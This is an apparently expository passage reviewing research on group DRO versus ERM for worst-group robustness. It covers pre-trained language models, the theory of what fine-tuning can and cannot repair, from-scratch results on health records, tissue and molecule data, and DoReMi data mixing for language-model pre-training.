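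Tu and colleagues did not test group DRO, but their results suggest that it should help most when the data contain useful counterexamples that ERM does not fully exploit. If the counterexamples are numerous and easy enough, a pre-trained model learns from them under ERM, and extra weight adds little. If there are none, group DRO has no examples to upweight. The negation groups in MultiNLI seem to fall between these extremes. The training data include 3,513 pairs with negation that are not contradictions, or 1.7% of the total. ERM gets only about two thirds of its worst group right, and group DRO does much better with the same pairs.

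Longer training helped with word overlap but not with negation. BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth epoch, although its average accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after three. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on negation, ERM's worst-group accuracy was practically the same after 20 epochs as after three, so longer training is no substitute for group DRO here.

### Stronger language models

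*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that finds groups automatically. An appendix compares ERM across several pre-trained models on MultiNLI. DeBERTa is a later language model than BERT and RoBERTa.

| | Batch size | Epochs | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32 | 3 | 82.8% | 65.9% | 17.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32 | 3 | 86.7% | 73.0% | 13.7 |
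| RoBERTa-base | 32 | 10 | 86.2% | 73.4% | 12.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32 | 15 | 86.1% | 73.8% | 12.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 128 | 15 | 87.0% | 77.3% | 9.7 |
| DeBERTa-base | 128 | 15 | 87.0% | 84.8% | 2.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 128 | 15 | 90.9% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that better models raise both accuracies but leave the gap between them unchanged. However, in their own figures the gap narrows from 17.0 to about 10 points. Part of the change came from longer training and larger batches, which raised worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points with the same RoBERTa weights.

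The DeBERTa-base row is probably wrong. The main results give this model a worst-group accuracy of 75.8% under ERM, which would make the gap about 11 points. They also list 84.8% as group DRO's average accuracy, so the appendix figure may be a copying error.

Group DRO still beat ERM on both newer models.

| | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Gain | Average, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
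| RoBERTa-base | 77.3% | 81.7% | 4.3 | 87.0% / 84.5% |
| DeBERTa-base | 75.8% | 84.2% | 8.4 | 87.0% / 84.8% |
| DeBERTa-base, ERM selected with group labels | 78.0% | 84.2% | 6.2 | 86.6% / 84.8% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because group DRO also used group labels for model selection. Its 6.2-point gain is smaller than the 10.4 points that Idrissi and colleagues measured with BERT, but ERM with DeBERTa also left fewer errors to remove. Group DRO removed 28% of ERM's errors with DeBERTa, 32% with BERT and only 19% with RoBERTa. These comparisons are approximate, because Paranjape and colleagues used the earlier group DRO algorithm of Oren and colleagues, which gives extra weight to a fixed fraction of the worst groups.

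The improvement did not extend to patterns outside the chosen groups. On pairs that break the link between word overlap and entailment, DeBERTa scored 45.5% with ERM and 43.1% with group DRO trained on the negation groups. RoBERTa scored 45.3% with ERM and 40.1% with group DRO. Someone who uses group DRO to reduce a model's reliance on one known clue should therefore test for reliance on others.

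Paranjape and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on CivilComments, where group DRO's benefit is harder to judge. Accuracy on toxic comments that mention Black people rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and on toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people from 53.1% to 83.8%. But average accuracy fell from 92.9% to 82.0%. Almost nine in ten training comments are non-toxic, so the model must have flagged many more non-toxic comments as toxic. The reported groups contain only toxic comments, so it is unclear whether accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups improved as much.

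### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods that build on group DRO also gain less with RoBERTa than with BERT. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* adds a penalty to group DRO's objective that discourages the last layer from using features of the spurious attribute. In the paper's own experiments with BERT, the method reached 76.8% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, only 0.8 points above the published group DRO figure. In independent tests reported in *UNMASK*, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.9% with BERT (a gain of 11.9 points) and from 71.3% to 77.0% with RoBERTa (a gain of 5.8 points).

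*UNMASK* has no result for group DRO. Its worst group contains only 87 test pairs, so each pair changes that group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The usual split is far larger, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 797 neutral pairs with negation in the validation set alone.

Results in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, May 2026) at first seem to contradict these gains. The team fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets in which the source of a text, or another attribute, predicts its label, then reversed this association in the test data. Worst-group accuracy on their version of MultiNLI was 36% with ERM, 35% with group DRO, 56% with upsampling and 63% with downsampling. Group DRO was within one point of ERM on all six datasets.

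Their MultiNLI task is different, however, because the model only has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, and the spurious attribute is whether the text is fiction. More importantly, Tan and colleagues defined group DRO's groups by the attribute alone, whereas the earlier studies combined it with the label.

That definition can make group DRO almost equivalent to ERM. In the training data, 80% of the pairs in one genre category are non-entailments, compared with 20% in the other. A classifier that used only the genre would be right 80% of the time in both categories, so the two groups would have equal losses and their weights would stay equal. With four groups, one for each combination of genre and label, the same classifier would score 100% on two and 0% on the other two, and group DRO would shift weight to the pairs the classifier gets wrong. Upsampling and downsampling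 balanced all four combinations, which probably explains much of their lead.

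## Which failures pre-training can repair and which it cannot

In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, pre-training raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 68 points on Waterbirds but by only 7 on CelebA. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They argue that pre-training helps a model handle inputs unlike its training data, but does not stop it from learning the biases in that data. If they are right, group DRO should stay useful after pre-training, because it targets those biases. CelebA fits this prediction well, but Waterbirds fits only if one allows for its small number of training images.

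### Poor extrapolation and biased data

A model trained to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs may fail on photographs taken at night because nothing in its training data resembled them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this failure poor extrapolation.

Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that these proportions are reversed in the test data. The training data includes both indoor dogs and outdoor cats, so the test data contains no new combinations of animal and setting. The model may still fail because bias in the training data led it to rely on the setting.

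A change in the data is "in-support" if every new input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and "out-of-support" otherwise. The changes in Waterbirds and CelebA are in-support because all four groups in each dataset appear in training.

### What fine-tuning replaces and what it leaves alone

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a linear model with weights $w$, inputs $x$ and labels $y = \pm 1$. Gradient descent starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which are either random or pre-trained, and minimises

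$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ that is smaller than the full input space, which means that some features never vary in the training data. The loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear model can separate perfectly. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then ends at

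$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The training data alone determine $w^*$, which lies in $W$. The other term is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to $W$, which training does not change.

This holds for the same reason as Zhai and colleagues' result. Gradient steps only add multiples of the training inputs, so they never leave $W$. The loss has exactly one minimum in $W$, so training reaches the same point from any start.

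For example, suppose a model has two features, background and feet. The background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the feet are +1 if webbed, −1 if not and 0 if hidden. In training, the background matches the type of bird in three quarters of the pictures of each class, and the feet are always hidden. ERM then raises the background weight until the model gives the matching class a probability of 75%, which happens at a weight of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The weight on the feet never changes because that feature is always 0.

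Training from scratch starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1.10, 0). Suppose a pre-trained model ignores backgrounds and associates webbed feet with waterbirds, so it starts at (0, 2). Fine-tuning takes it to (1.10, 2). It still associates webbed feet with waterbirds, but it now relies on the background as much as the model trained from scratch does.

Group DRO would set the background weight to zero here, because any other value raises the loss on either the matching or the mismatched groups. It too leaves the weight for feet unchanged. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the correct class for a waterbird on land.

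| | Final weights | Feet hidden | Webbed feet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, from scratch | (1.10, 0) | 25% | 25% |
| ERM, pre-trained | (1.10, 2) | 25% | 71% |
| Group DRO, from scratch | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Group DRO, pre-trained | (0, 2) | 50% | 88% |

With hidden feet, pre-training makes no difference and group DRO helps equally from either start. With visible feet, the combination does best.

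Pre-training can also introduce failures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues on a model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. The fine-tuned model remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, unlike a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

### Where real fine-tuning departs from the theory

The theorem describes the end of training, but fine-tuning often stops sooner. In the example above, ten steps of size 0.1 on the average loss raise the background weight only to 0.22, so the model still benefits from starting at zero. Similarly, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that real networks pre-trained on larger datasets were unusually robust partway through fine-tuning but lost this advantage by convergence.

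The assumption that the loss has a minimum fails when a network can fit every training example. If the background matched the label in every training picture, the weight for the background would keep growing and eventually exceed the weight for feet, which would stay at 2. Deep networks also change their features during training, whereas the inputs of a logistic regression are fixed.

The most important departure for Waterbirds is its small training set. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and 4,795 pictures span a subspace of at most 4,795 dimensions. A new picture of a waterbird on land will almost certainly lie partly outside this subspace, even though it comes from a group in the training data. The theorem therefore allows pre-training to help with in-support pictures too. Being outside the subspace implies being out-of-support only if the training set is large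 enough to cover the distribution it was drawn from.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not measure robustness by accuracy on the changed data alone, because a better model usually does better on both the original and the changed data. They plot the two accuracies of many models trained from scratch, fit a line, and ask how far a pre-trained model lies above it. This distance is its effective robustness:

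$$\text{ER} = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}} - \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}) + b\right)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on data like the training data, $\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}$ is accuracy on the changed data, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fitted line. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and using it makes the relationship closer to a straight line.

With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 84.1% accuracy on the original data should reach 69.1% on the changed data, and one with 93.3% should reach 84.1%. If pre-training moves a model from the first pair of accuracies to the second, its accuracy on the changed data rises by 15 points but its effective robustness stays at zero. If the pre-trained model instead reached 88.0% on the changed data, its effective robustness would be 3.9 points.

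### Constructed and natural changes to ImageNet

To test the rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. They trained a vision transformer from scratch on each version as a baseline, then fine-tuned two pre-trained transformers of the same size. One was CLIP, and the other was AugReg, a model pre-trained to classify images.

| | Training data | Test data | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
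|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half the images have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | All tints random | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are rare and 500 common | Frequencies reversed | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tints | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Normal images | Images upside down | Substantial |

Pre-training gave an advantage beyond the trend only where the test images looked new. Training the last layer before the rest of the network, a common way to protect pre-trained features, did not help on the two biased datasets. Low learning rates and short training preserved some robustness to the spurious tint when CLIP started as a working classifier, but they generally lowered accuracy on both the original and the changed data.

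Natural changes gave a similar but less clear-cut result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no pre-trained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points, including the largest, which had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness.

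Some drawings look almost like photographs, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate images that could pass for ImageNet pictures from those that could not. They did the same for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and cartoons. On both datasets, pre-training helped much more with the unfamiliar-looking images, even after they were reweighted to match the difficulty of the familiar-looking ones. But the results for familiar-looking images are less certain, because there were only 162 among the 50,889 sketches and 588 among the 30,000 renditions.

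Larger pre-training datasets seem to help with unfamiliar data. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that effective robustness after fine-tuning depended mainly on the amount of pre-training data. Naganuma et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, found that larger models and larger pre-training datasets improved performance outside the training distribution. The ImageNet-V2 result suggests that scale does not bring the same benefit when the new data look familiar.

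### Combining pre-training with bias correction

If pre-training and bias correction address different failures, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMOW, where the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. A model must handle newer images and do well in every region. They pre-trained with CLIP, corrected for bias with DFR, and compared worst-region accuracy with a baseline of 100 ResNet-50 models trained from scratch.

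Pre-training and DFR each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. They corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either method corrected alone. But part of DFR's benefit on FMOW may again come from adapting to newer images, because its validation images came from outside the training distribution. The experiment did not include group DRO, which barely outperformed ERM on this dataset with the seven pre-trained models of Liu, Xu and colleagues.

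A second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In training, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their class. The test images had random tints and a black border not seen in training. Here the researchers corrected the bias by training on randomly tinted images. Combining this with CLIP pre-training gave the highest test accuracy, though not the highest effective robustness. The two methods overlapped more in the images they corrected, probably because the model had to both ignore the tint and cope with the border in every test image.

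### Sixty-four balanced images

The researchers also asked whether a pre-trained model needs a large fine-tuning dataset if the data are free of bias. They took CelebA pictures of women and used an image editor to change only the hair colour, from blond to brown or black or the other way round. The new dataset included both the original and the edited copy of each picture, so age, hairstyle and every other attribute except hair colour had the same distribution in both classes.

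CLIP fine-tuned on the full CelebA dataset had hardly better worst-group accuracy than the trend for models trained from scratch would predict. Fine-tuning it on 64 images from a small, balanced dataset containing only women gave high accuracy and much higher effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on the balanced images were also robust for their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. The pre-trained model also generalised better from women to men.

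The balanced data may be only part of the reason the model trained on 64 images was robust. Staying close to its starting point may also have helped, as in the tint experiment with short training. CLIP began as a working classifier for the words "blond" and "non-blond", and each update used all 64 images, so 16 passes through the data made only 16 updates. Sixteen passes through full CelebA take at least 5,000 updates. Fine-tuning on 64 ordinary CelebA images for 16 updates would help separate the two explanations. A simpler set of images of women, half blond and half non-blond, also worked, though less well than the edited pairs.

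Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pre-training cannot repair bias applies to ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. They note that averaging a fine-tuned CLIP model with the original, which has never learned from the biased dataset, can improve robustness even when bias is the main problem.

### Why Waterbirds improves anyway

ERM's large improvement on Waterbirds seems to contradict the rule, because the test images come from the same four groups as the training images. The apparent contradiction arises partly because effective robustness and worst-group accuracy measure different things. Pre-training can raise accuracy in every group by teaching a network to recognise birds, but the network may still rely on the background as much as an equally accurate network trained from scratch.

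It is hard to test whether this accounts for all of the improvement. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on Waterbirds was at most 67% from scratch and at least 94% after pre-training. Estimating effective robustness would therefore require extending the from-scratch trend far beyond the data to predict worst-group accuracy at 94% average accuracy.

The number of counterexamples also matters. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues raised the share of ImageNet pictures with a class-specific tint to 90%, leaving about 130 randomly tinted pictures per class, pre-trained models did show some effective robustness. The researchers suggest that random tints had become so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pre-trained models extrapolated better from the few examples left. They interpret Tu and colleagues' results on language models in the same way. Waterbirds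 may be a similar case, since it has 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water.

Last-layer retraining showed that the main problem on CelebA is how the network weights its features. Pre-training does not fix this, so a method that corrects the weighting keeps most of its gain with pre-trained models.

On MultiNLI, pre-training supplies much of the ability that a network trained from scratch lacks, but enough bias remains for group DRO to improve worst-group accuracy by about 10 points over ERM.

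The distinction between extrapolation and bias therefore only partly resolves the conflict. It explains why group DRO can still help after pre-training, but not how much. That also depends on how well the pre-trained network already recognises the core feature and how much it can learn from a few counterexamples under ERM.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained models with both ERM and group DRO, each from scratch and from ImageNet weights. Testing the claim about shrinking gains requires these four combinations, but the study measured average accuracy on balanced test sets instead of worst-group accuracy. The figures below are averages over five image datasets and several kinds of distribution shift, including spurious correlations, uneven data and attribute values missing from training.

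| | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% |
| Group DRO, ResNet-18 | 63.3% | 81.2% |
| Gain | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Pre-training added 18 to 19 points to both methods. Group DRO made almost no difference, whether training started from scratch or from a pre-trained model. Its gains were within the margins of error in both cases, so there was no sizeable from-scratch gain that pre-training could have reduced.

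Group DRO had few counterexamples to learn from, because only 1% of the training examples broke the spurious correlation. Three of the five datasets had between 65 and 127 training images in this 1% condition, so each of the three had about one counterexample. Jeon and colleagues also chose hyperparameters on validation data with the same bias as the training data.

Pre-training improved accuracy under every kind of change, including spurious correlations. This is compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, because plain accuracy also includes improvements that the trend would predict. Spurious correlations remained the hardest problem. With pre-trained weights, most methods did better than general vision-language models when the training data were merely uneven or incomplete, but worse when the data contained a spurious correlation.

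Medical images give a more direct example of a bias that survives fine-tuning. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a network that reads text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays, which correlate with how common a disease is at the hospital that made the image. After all its layers were fine-tuned, the network still relied on the annotation in 121 of the 123 X-rays where it had done so before. The annotations helped predict disease in the training data, so further training on that data did not discourage their use. The study recommends removing the annotations before training or penalising the part of the network that reads them.

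## Group DRO from scratch on health records, field data and web text

Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that DRO methods bring large gains when models train from scratch. Their main evidence was JTT on Waterbirds, where the networks had barely learned to recognise birds. Studies of patient records, tissue samples, molecules and web text test this conclusion more broadly, using networks that also started from random weights. In most of them group DRO did no better than ERM, and in some it did clearly worse.

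### Patient records

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested group DRO on five prediction tasks. Three used records from 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two used the first 48 hours of data from two public intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients, to predict death in hospital. The models were small feedforward networks and, for intensive care, also recurrent networks, which process measurements in sequence, all without pre-training.

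The team grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, and compared ERM with five versions of group DRO. One was the original algorithm, two adjusted each group's loss for its size, one subtracted the part of the loss due to how common the outcome is, and one moved weight towards groups with a low AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

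When predicting deaths in the Stanford data, ERM had an AUC of 0.827 overall but only 0.73 for patients aged 18 to 30 and for those aged 75 to 90. Group DRO improved results for just one of the 13 groups, on one of three measures. It cut the average gap between predicted and actual risk for the oldest patients by 0.0037, from 0.0068. With 39 comparisons at 95% confidence, chance alone would produce about one such improvement. When group DRO used the age groups, AUC fell for younger patients and their predicted risks became less accurate.

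Results on the other four tasks were similar. Some versions of group DRO improved the overall accuracy of predicted risks for long stays, but not the loss. No version improved on ERM for readmission, and ERM was best for every group in intensive care. Tuning may have favoured ERM a little, since group DRO reused the network settings that worked best for ERM, but Pfohl and colleagues tuned group DRO's step size, sampling and stopping rule.

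Part of the problem is that the groups face very different risks. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. If a model knows only a group's death rate $r$, the lowest average loss it can reach is

$$-r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which is 0.171 for the older group and 0.037 for the younger one. Group DRO would therefore favour the oldest patients even if the model had learned equally little about both groups. The version that subtracts this quantity did the least damage to younger patients, but it did not beat ERM either.

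A more basic obstacle is that the inputs to the Stanford models included age, sex, race and ethnicity. The best prediction for a 40-year-old woman with a given medical history is the death rate among such patients, and changing the weight on her age group doesn't change that rate. A flexible network with enough data should therefore make the same predictions under any group weights. Waterbirds is different because its groups combine the background with the label. When a network can't make out the bird in a picture with a land background, extra weight on waterbirds on land raises the probability it assigns to "waterbird".

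Real data are finite, so weighting could still have helped a small group. But only about 170 of the 24,638 Stanford patients aged 18 to 30 died, and weighting doesn't add more examples. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting data on more patients from the groups in question, or more informative records about them.

### Tissue samples and molecules

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compared ERM and group DRO on ten datasets from real applications, and at least two of its models started from random weights. One is an image network that detects tumours in tissue samples (Camelyon17). Another is a graph network that predicts the biological activity of molecules (OGB-MolPCBA), for which the paper describes no pre-training. The molecules are grouped by scaffold, meaning their core structure.

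| | Training groups | Test groups | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (accuracy) | 3 hospitals | 1 new hospital | 70.3% ± 6.4 | 68.4% ± 7.3 |
| Molecules (average precision) | 44,930 scaffolds | 43,793 new scaffolds | 27.2% ± 0.3 | 22.4% ± 0.6 |

Average precision is high when a model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Neither figure is a worst-group accuracy in the usual sense, because no test group appeared in training.

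The drop on tissue samples is well within the noise, since the difference has a standard error of about three points even with ten runs per method. Both methods did well on new images from the three training hospitals, with 93.2% for ERM and 93.7% for group DRO. The difficulty was the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues had chosen because its images looked the most different. Shifting weight among the three training hospitals does little to address that difference. But when they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

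On molecules, the 4.8-point drop is about twelve times its standard error. The training scaffolds contain 7.8 molecules on average, so a high group loss may come from one or two unusual molecules. Group DRO also sampled every training scaffold equally often, although none of them appear in the test set. A molecule from a scaffold of two was sampled about four times as often as under ERM, and molecules from the largest scaffolds were sampled far less often.

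Group DRO beat ERM on only one of the ten WILDS datasets, CivilComments, where the model was a pre-trained DistilBERT and the test groups were also in the training data.

### News, reviews and excess loss

Language models offer a positive case. They are usually measured by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per word, so lower is better. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained transformers on restaurant reviews and news sentences and tested them on reviews. A model trained with ERM on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32. When news made up 90% of the training data, perplexity rose to 43.

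The method automatically sorts sentences into ten topics and, at each step, trains mainly on the worst-performing topics that together make up a chosen share of the data. It lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, reversing half of the increase caused by adding news to the training data.

Better predictions for one source can mean worse predictions for the other, because the first words of a sentence often aren't enough to identify its source. Suppose an opening is equally common in both sources, and the next word is "was" 80% of the time in reviews and 20% of the time in news. If reviews make up 10% of the data, the best single estimate of the probability of "was" is 26%. With equal weights, it is 50%. The group weights therefore change the best prediction here, unlike in the hospital example.

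News is harder to predict than reviews however good the model is, so the method put nearly all the weight on news when it used raw losses. The weight went to noisy groups in much the same way in Piratla and colleagues' experiments. To make the method work well, Oren and colleagues had to measure each topic's loss against that of a simple baseline model, which predicts each word from the one before it.

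Suppose a model has a loss of 4.1 on news and 3.7 on reviews, and the baseline losses are 4.0 and 3.3. Raw loss would put more weight on news, but the excess over the baseline is 0.1 on news and 0.4 on reviews, so the weight moves to reviews. This excess is close to the regret that Agarwal and Zhang later proposed, but it uses a trained model's loss in place of the lowest achievable loss.

### Choosing the data for a large language model

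Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, applied excess loss to the pre-training of large language models. The training text comes from many sources, or domains, and someone has to decide how much of each to include. DoReMi uses group DRO to make that decision and then discards the model that group DRO trained. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model with ERM on a default mixture of domains.
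2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Draw equally from all domains and update each domain's weight $\alpha_i$ according to its excess loss.
3. Average the weights over the whole run.
4. Train the large model with ERM on text drawn in those proportions.

The excess loss of domain $i$ is an average over its tokens (words or pieces of words), with negative values set to zero:

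$$\lambda_i = \text{mean}\,\max\left(\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\, 0\right), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{\lambda_i}$$

After each update, the algorithm rescales the weights as usual and mixes in a small equal share for every domain, so that none disappears.

The main experiment used The Pile, a collection of 22 domains, from computer code to emails. With a proxy of 280 million parameters, the share of general web pages in the training mixture rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture had a lower loss than the baseline in all 22 domains, and the worst-domain loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46. Average accuracy on five language tasks rose from 20.0% to 26.6%. The model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 of 200,000 training steps, and the two small models added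 only 8% to the computation.

To explain how the loss could fall even in domains that had lost most of their data, Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random text both need few examples, which frees data for the domains in between. They also suggest that learning from those domains carries over to others. They illustrate the first point with three sources that have a vocabulary of only three tokens. The model estimates each source's token probabilities separately, starting from the assumption that all tokens are equally likely, which it weights as one observation. The table applies their error formula to a budget of 30 tokens.

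| Source | True token probabilities | Error with 10 tokens from each | Error with 11, 19 and 0 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1, 0, 0 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Intermediate | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Random | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.055 | 0 |

The new allocation lowers the error for every source. The example relies on a starting assumption that happens to be exactly right for the random source, so it shows only that such an improvement is possible.

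The comparison with the reference model is essential. When the team ran group DRO on raw loss, without this comparison, a 280-million-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture did worse than the baseline in all 22 domains, and the worst-domain loss rose from 2.39 to 2.66.

On the GLaM dataset, which has eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as weighting the domains equally. A second round, with a reference model trained on the first round's mixture, matched domain weights that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

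### The model that group DRO trains

Since DoReMi's final model trains with ERM, its success is weak evidence for group DRO as a way to train a model. The discarded proxies are a better test, and Xie and colleagues report results for them at four sizes. The table gives the worst-domain loss and, in brackets, how many of the 22 domains a model beat the baseline in.

| Parameters | ERM, default mixture | Group DRO proxy | ERM, DoReMi mixture |
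|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 (19) | 2.19 (22) |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 (0) | 2.14 (15) |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 (0) | 2.00 (17) |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 (0) | 1.92 (19) |

Group DRO helped only the smallest proxy model. The three larger proxies did worse than ERM in every domain, so group DRO failed even at its own objective of minimising the worst-domain excess loss. A copy of the reference model would have done better, because its excess loss is zero in every domain by definition.

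Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy performs poorly because it multiplies the losses of domains with high weights instead of drawing more examples from them. With equal sampling, web pages supply one example in 22, so at a weight of 61% each one counts 13 times as much as it would with equal weights, while most of the batch counts for almost nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the largest proxy's weights were more even, with no domain above 33%, and it still did worst relative to ERM.

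The choice of proxy also affects the mixture. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave most weight to a different web collection and only 12% to general web pages. The headline gain of 6.5 points in task accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model came with the 280-million-parameter proxy, the best of four sizes tried. The other three gave gains of only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

### Later tests of DoReMi

Other teams have had less success with DoReMi. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, reimplemented it on Dolma, a collection of 15 text sources with 2.1 trillion tokens. They trained models of up to 4.1 billion parameters and ranked 15 mixing methods by their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They tested one setting with more text than the models could use and another where text was scarce enough that most mixtures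 had to repeat some of it. DoReMi needs a mixture for its reference model, so they tried three. The table gives average ranks at the largest scale, where 1 is best.

| Starting mixture | Ample text: mixture itself | Ample text: DoReMi | Scarce text: mixture itself | Scarce text: DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| In proportion to size | 10.4 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
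| Chosen by hand | 9.5 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |

DoReMi ranked below its starting mixture in all six comparisons. UniMax, a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible across sources while limiting how often any source repeats, averaged 3.8 with ample text and 3.7 with scarce text. These results count somewhat less against DoReMi because it does not optimise for benchmark questions, but better results on such tasks were a large part of the original case for it.

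Repetition also limits what we can learn from a small experiment. Giving sources equal shares worked fairly well when text was ample but badly when it was scarce, because the small sources then repeat many times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) treats this as a reason why data-mixture experiments do not scale.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. No existing method, DoReMi included, consistently beat equal sampling on average perplexity. They describe each method by how it expects the loss on source $i$ to respond to the share $p_j$ of source $j$:

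$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

DoReMi's updates amount to setting $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. This means treating training on programming forums, for example, as having no effect on performance on computer code. That assumption fits poorly with Xie and colleagues' own explanation of their results, which relies on learning that carries over between domains. Chen and colleagues instead estimate all the $A_{ij}$ during training. Their method beat equal sampling on all six combinations, but by only 0.27 perplexity points on average.

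*DataFlex* (2026) reports a more favourable result for DoReMi, which lowered the perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 5% compared with training on the sources in their natural proportions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, rose from 25.2% to 25.6%, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. DoReMi remains a common baseline for new mixing methods, such as those in *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) and *SampleMix* (2025).

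### Where gains from scratch come from

The clearest contrast is between two studies that trained networks from random weights on Camelyon17 tissue images. In Delzer and Bender's two versions of the dataset, the hospital's colour cast was correlated with the diagnosis, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points. In WILDS, half the images from every hospital show tumours, so the hospital gives no clue to the diagnosis, and group DRO brought no gain. WILDS also tested on a hospital that was not in the training data. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, but the random starting weights cannot, since both studies used them.

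Group DRO can produce a large gain even when groups are small, as it did for Delzer and Bender with only eight training images in each rare group. But the molecule groups were not built around a misleading feature, so group DRO offered little potential gain there to offset its unreliable estimates of each group's loss.

Putting the losses on a comparable scale seems necessary when some groups are harder than others, but it is not enough. The larger DoReMi proxies used excess loss and still did worse than ERM everywhere, and the version of group DRO that adjusted for death rates brought no general improvement in predicting hospital deaths.

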